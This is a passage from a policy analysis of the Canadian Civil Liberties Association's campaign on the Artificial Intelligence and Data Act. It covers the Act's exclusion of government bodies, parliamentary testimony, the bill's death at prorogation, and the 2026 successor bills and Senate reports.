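The CCLA asked Parliament to remove section 3(2) (Recommendation 20), to add public-sector AI to the Act's purposes (Recommendation 21) and to change the wording throughout, including the title of Part 1, which referred to the private sector (Recommendation 22). It accepted that Canada has traditionally had separate privacy laws for government and business, but argued that AI makes the separation hard to maintain because public bodies buy their tools from companies and public contracts help companies develop them. Konikoff and colleagues expected some organisations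 to exploit an unclear boundary between the public and private sectors.

Their main example was Clearview AI's collection of facial images from social networks. Police forces in several Canadian jurisdictions, including the RCMP, used its service to identify people. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group cited the RCMP's unlawful use of Clearview as the kind of abuse that AIDA would not have prevented. Because the company collected the images and the police searched them, a law that applied to only one of them would not have covered what the other did.

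Under the amended AIDA, Clearview would have had a supplier's duties, such as testing its safeguards, before selling the service in Canada. The RCMP would have had no duty under the Act to have a person oversee the matches, to report serious harm or to tell the public that it used the system. Sam Andrey of the Dais called this a "double standard" at the November hearing. Bringing the police under AIDA, as the CCLA proposed, would not have dealt with the scraping itself unless Parliament had also accepted the CCLA's wider definition of harm.

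In the submission's second example from government, facial recognition had played a role in the immigration department's decision to revoke the refugee status of a Black woman from Africa. The department itself made the decision, so a duty on the supplier alone would not have given her an explanation from the department.

Recommendation 20, which called for deleting section 3(2), would have brought only the contractors of the defence department, CSIS and CSE under the Act. The three bodies themselves are federal institutions, so section 3(1) would still have excluded them. To cover them, Parliament would have had to change section 3(1) and extend the Act's main duties beyond trade. Recommendation 22 was broad enough to include those changes but did not specify them.

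The Monitoring Group made the stronger case for covering contractors. It argued that a tool built for a security agency could leak, be stolen or end up on sale in countries with weak AI laws. It expected the government to answer that AIDA would apply once a company sold such a tool commercially, and replied that the agency's own use of the tool could do serious damage before then. McSorley told the committee that these systems would face "absolutely no independent regulation or oversight". That overstates it, since Canada has independent bodies that review its security agencies, and the Monitoring Group's own amendments would have sent those bodies the Commissioner's confidential reports. But they review what agencies do and do not require a software company to test for bias before delivery.

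### The government's replies

One reason for the exclusion was constitutional. AIDA rested on Parliament's power over trade and commerce, which is a poor basis for regulating a city police force or a provincial hospital. Adding the public sector to the Act's purposes, as Recommendation 21 proposed, could not have enlarged that power. But this does not explain the exclusion of federal institutions, because Parliament can set rules for federal departments without relying on its power over trade, as it did in the Privacy Act.

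ISED also argued that government institutions work in a different legal setting, and that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds them more strictly than it binds companies. The Charter lets people challenge a discriminatory decision by police or a department, but they must first learn that an AI system was involved and then go to court. AIDA was meant to make organisations look for such problems before anyone was hurt, and the Charter contains no equivalent duty to test software.

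The Privacy Act does not fill the gap either. Cofone (2026) explains in *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* that the Act regulates what institutions collect from people, requires them to give notice, and lets people see what was collected. But AI can infer new personal information from data that an institution gathered for another reason. If a department used travel records to predict which applicants were likely to be ill, rules on collection would offer little protection against the prediction. Cofone adds that some of AI's harms fall on whole populations, which is similar to the CCLA's argument about harm to groups.

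The government's most specific answer was the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service. According to the Library of Parliament's *Privacy and Artificial Intelligence in Canada* (2025), the directive requires institutions to explain an administrative decision to the person affected, including the role of the automated system and the data it used. They must also train their staff and get approval at a level that rises with the system's impact, up to the Treasury Board. The directive is stricter on explanations than AIDA, which would not have entitled a rejected job applicant to one from a private employer.

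The directive is weakly enforced because it is not a legal obligation under the Privacy Act, so the Privacy Commissioner cannot investigate an institution for ignoring it. The Dais and the McGill centre added that it binds only certain institutions and does not cover internal uses such as hiring. They pointed to the defence department's use of AI hiring services and cited a 2021 *Globe and Mail* report in which the Privacy Commissioner said the department had skirted federal rules on AI. ISED's list treated AI in hiring as high-impact. A private employer that used such software across provincial borders would have faced fines for neglecting its duties, but the defence department would not have.

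Andrey conceded that bringing government under AIDA would not be "an easy amendment job", and the question of enforcement made it harder. If Parliament had removed the exclusions but kept the Commissioner inside ISED, an industry ministry official would have had to investigate the RCMP, CSIS and the defence department, and the industry minister would have decided whether to order them to stop.

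## From amending the Act to asking for its withdrawal

Between July 2023 and April 2024, the CCLA moved from asking for changes to AIDA to asking the government to withdraw it. Its objections to the content of the Act stayed much the same, but its position hardened because of how the government and Parliament were handling the bill.

### The petition, the letters and the testimony

The petition the CCLA launched in July 2023 asked for the Act to be improved, not removed. It had more than 6,500 signatures in September and more than 8,000 by early November. In its September submission, the CCLA was willing to accept either improvement or removal.

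Some of the CCLA's allies had wanted to stop the Act earlier. OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023) refers to a March 2023 letter that the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group published under the heading "Vote Against AIDA". MPs could have voted against AIDA without losing the privacy reform, because the Speaker had ruled in November 2022 that the House would vote on AIDA separately from the rest of Bill C-27. The House approved both in April 2023.

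The CCLA signed the joint letter, which went to Champagne on 25 September 2023, the day before the committee began its study. The 45 signatories were 19 organisations and 26 individuals, including Teresa Scassa and Michael Geist, another law professor at the University of Ottawa. They asked Champagne to remove AIDA from Bill C-27 so that it could go through its own process. They admitted that the idea faced "significant resistance". The CCLA's press release, *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach*, listed five minimum changes in case the government refused. Four repeated objections from the CCLA's submission, and the other was a commitment to consult far more people outside the industry.

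When Daniel Konikoff testified to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 2 November, he was still open to several options for AIDA. He told MPs that it needed "fundamental rethinking" if they were not going to scrap it, reset it or separate it from the bill. He was not asking them to start again on the CPPA.

Ryan Williams, a Conservative MP, then asked each witness to score AIDA from one to ten. Konikoff first said "south of five", then settled on two after Tim McSorley of the Monitoring Group gave it a two. Sam Andrey of the Dais gave it "maybe a three" and called the Act well intended. No witness gave a score clearly above three, but this was a panel of critics, so the scores are weak evidence of what experts in general thought.

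After Champagne published his amendments at the end of November, the CCLA joined 11 other organisations and 18 individuals in a letter to the committee's chair, OpenMedia's *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023). They no longer thought separating AIDA was enough, and wanted the committee to recommend a public consultation, not led by ISED alone, followed by a substantial redraft. In the meantime, they wanted the committee to restart its hearings on AIDA and hold them separately.

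On 25 April 2024 the CCLA (2024) announced that it had joined about 60 signatories in asking Champagne to withdraw AIDA from Bill C-27 and hold a full public consultation. It called the Act "a disaster for privacy and human rights". The group was broader than before, and the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024) lists a Quebec teachers' federation, a marketing trade association and a firearms research institute alongside the usual civil liberties groups. The signatories asked the government to bring back an improved AIDA after consulting, and did not oppose AI legislation as such. In March, some of them had also endorsed a package of minimum amendments in case the government went ahead with the Act.

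By then, the complaint also covered funding. The federal budget that spring set aside $5.1 million for the AI and Data Commissioner. According to the Privacy and Access Council, that was an eighth of what the Privacy Commissioner's office receives, while the government had budgeted $2 billion to stimulate the AI industry.

### The case against the process

The signatories' main procedural complaint was that the government had tabled AIDA without first asking the public what an AI law should do. Champagne told the committee that ISED had held 300 meetings with businesses, academics and civil society. Andrew Clement, a signatory and emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, disputed this in a letter of 6 December 2023. He found that there appeared to have been far fewer meetings and that the participants were mostly businesses. Even 300 meetings would not have been a public consultation,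 which is open to anyone.

Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal MP, told the November hearing that Bill C-27 had gone through four years of consultation with companies, civil society and academics. That is a better defence of the bill's privacy parts, which were based on an earlier bill, than of AIDA, which was new.

The critics also argued that AIDA was taking up time that the committee needed for privacy. Konikoff, for example, spent most of his five-minute opening statement on privacy as a human right, the definition of sensitive information, and the CPPA's exceptions to consent. He then told MPs that he had hardly touched on AIDA's narrow definition of harm, its lack of transparency duties, or its exclusion of security agencies. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia said at the same hearing that he could not address both halves of the bill "at the length they deserve", and chose to begin with privacy.

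The late amendments made this worse. The government promised a major rewrite of AIDA on the first day of the committee's study, but the committee did not receive the full text, which ran to 38 pages with explanatory material, until two months later. By then many witnesses had testified and the committee had received more than 40 written briefs, all about a text the minister now proposed to replace. The committee had planned to hear its AIDA witnesses last, to give Champagne time to finish the amendments, but several signatories of the December letter had already appeared.

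Committees exist partly to amend bills, and some of Champagne's changes addressed the CCLA's own objections, most obviously that the Act didn't define high-impact systems. It would be odd to fault the government for responding to criticism. But the December signatories were right on a narrower point, that people who had commented on the old text needed a chance to comment on the new one. The committee could have given them that chance without sending the Act back for redrafting.

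### The case for pressing on

Other specialists wanted Parliament to move faster. In April 2023, 75 AI experts signed an open letter that urged quick passage of AIDA.

At the November hearing, Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal MP, said that companies were already using AI and the law was already behind, but witnesses were telling him to slow down and start over. He asked Konikoff how long that would take. Konikoff said that it was not his job to set a timeline.

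Andrey also made an economic argument, telling MPs that only about 4% of Canadian businesses were using AI and that a good law could help more of them adopt it. Small companies have no lawyers to check whether a product might get them into trouble, so they would benefit from knowing that the AI they bought had to meet legal standards. He shared many of the CCLA's objections but focused on improving the Act if it went ahead.

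McSorley responded to Van Bynen that he understood from the minister that AIDA's regulations would not be ready until 2025, so Parliament could use that time to consult the public and write a better law. The September letter's signatories had similarly argued that improving AIDA would not mean starting from scratch and that rules could still take effect in 2025.

This answer was too optimistic. The 2025 date assumed that Parliament would pass AIDA first and that officials would then write the regulations. A new bill would have needed consultation, redrafting and passage through both houses before the government could make regulations under it. The critics' timetable could have worked only if the new Act had left much less to regulations, or if officials had drafted the regulations alongside the bill. But McSorley was right that passing AIDA in 2023 would not have protected anyone immediately,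 because most of its duties depended on regulations that had not been written.

Hatfield doubted that Canada needed to legislate before its peers. He feared that weak rules would turn the country into an "AI dumping ground" for practices banned in the United States or the European Union. But a country with no AI law is open to the same practices, so his fear was a stronger reason to improve AIDA than to delay it.

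While Parliament deliberated, the government relied on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. McSorley told the committee that self-regulation was inadequate and that the consultation on the code had been rushed. Delay therefore had a drawback that the critics themselves acknowledged, since these companies could decline to follow the only federal rules specific to their AI systems.

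### January 2025

Parliament never settled the argument because Bill C-27 died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* recounts. Prorogation ends a session and any government bills that have not passed.

When Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, the government had neither withdrawn AIDA nor split the bill, and the committee still had all three parts before it. The campaign may have delayed the bill, but the government's own rewrite also gave MPs a great deal of new material to study. The critics had wanted AIDA removed so that the committee could repair the privacy law, but prorogation killed both.

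No new AI bill followed. In May 2025 the CCLA joined 13 other civil society groups in calling for an overhaul of Canada's approach to digital policy. ISED then ran a consultation it called a "national sprint" and published the results on 3 February 2026. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, the results included many of the concerns that human rights groups and academics had raised, such as privacy, accountability and systemic bias. By then civil society groups had launched their own consultation, the People's Consultation on AI.

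### What the government proposed in June 2026

The government set out its new approach in June 2026. On 4 June it announced a national strategy, *AI for All*. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would place duties on social media and chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission. On 15 June Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36, which would replace the privacy rules for businesses, as the CPPA was meant to do.

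None of these is a new AIDA. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), the government had signalled in its strategy that it would deal with AI's risks through targeted laws. The AI Governance Tracker notes that Bill C-36 carries forward only the privacy half of Bill C-27. The CCLA's complaint that AIDA left "high-impact system" undefined is therefore moot, but the duties that AIDA would have attached to the term are also gone.

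The CCLA responded to Bill C-36 the day after Solomon introduced it. Tamir Israel, who directs its privacy, surveillance and technology programme, said the bill placed "scant constraints on AI", whereas in 2023 the CCLA had complained that AIDA's duties were vague. Israel had signed the April 2024 letter in a personal capacity.

Bill C-36 recognises privacy as a fundamental right, which the CCLA had asked for in both the CPPA and AIDA. But the association called the recognition "purely rhetorical", because other provisions would make commercial interests and trade obligations core considerations in applying the law. It had made much the same complaint about Bill C-27. OpenMedia, its ally in the campaign, welcomed the recognition.

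The CCLA saw a new transparency measure for algorithmic decisions as one of the bill's improvements. But it argued that the gains would be weakened by broad consent exceptions for business activities and by loose rules for data that companies have stripped of direct identifiers but not fully anonymised. Konikoff had objected to similar exceptions in the CPPA.

AIDA would have required companies to look for discrimination in high-impact systems, though it defined the problem imperfectly. The CCLA saw no effective protection against AI's harms in Bill C-36. Bill C-34 addresses some of those harms, such as a chatbot giving people access to harmful content, but it does not regulate AI in general.

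The CCLA has arguably lost ground on independent enforcement. Bill C-27 would have left privacy enforcement to the Privacy Commissioner. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* says that the new bill would give that job to the Digital Safety Commission, which would report to Solomon and have members appointed by the cabinet. A commission is further removed from a minister than AIDA's Commissioner would have been, but Solomon is also responsible for attracting AI investment, which revives the conflict of interest that the critics saw in AIDA. Their September 2023 letter cited OECD guidance that asking a regulator to develop an industry can weaken its work and public trust in it. The CCLA, whose 2023 petition had asked for a larger role for the Privacy Commissioner, objected that Bill C-36 would dilute that role.

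Bill C-36 covers private companies. The CCLA criticised it for leaving out federal political parties and for not addressing police use of the large stores of data that companies hold. A case like the RCMP's use of Clearview AI would still raise the problem that the CCLA described in 2023.

The bill would allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue, the same as AIDA's highest fines. But Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites an estimate by Geist that the bill would not take effect until about 2030. It was at first reading when Parliament rose for the summer. On 19 September, when *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported on it, its fate still depended on the autumn session.

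### Two Senate committees

Two committees of the Senate, Parliament's appointed upper house, studied AI in the first half of 2026. One of them, the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that without "a human rights lens" the harms of AI may outweigh its benefits. Like the CCLA, it named algorithmic discrimination and the lack of meaningful accountability mechanisms among the problems. It also looked at public services, workplaces and schools, whereas AIDA had excluded federal institutions.

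The Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology came closer to the CCLA's demands. It held six meetings with 29 witnesses before presenting its interim report, the *Eleventh Report* (2026), on 18 June. The committee urged the government to write a comprehensive AI law, with testing before a system goes into use, an independent regulator and continuing consultation. The law would also modernise the Privacy Act.

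The senators differed with the CCLA on some points. They wanted the law to be "flexible" and "agile", much as Champagne's office had described AIDA. They also favoured a single national regulator for AI, like the proposed Digital Safety Commission but with wider responsibilities, but the CCLA wants the Privacy Commissioner to remain the steward of privacy protection in business.
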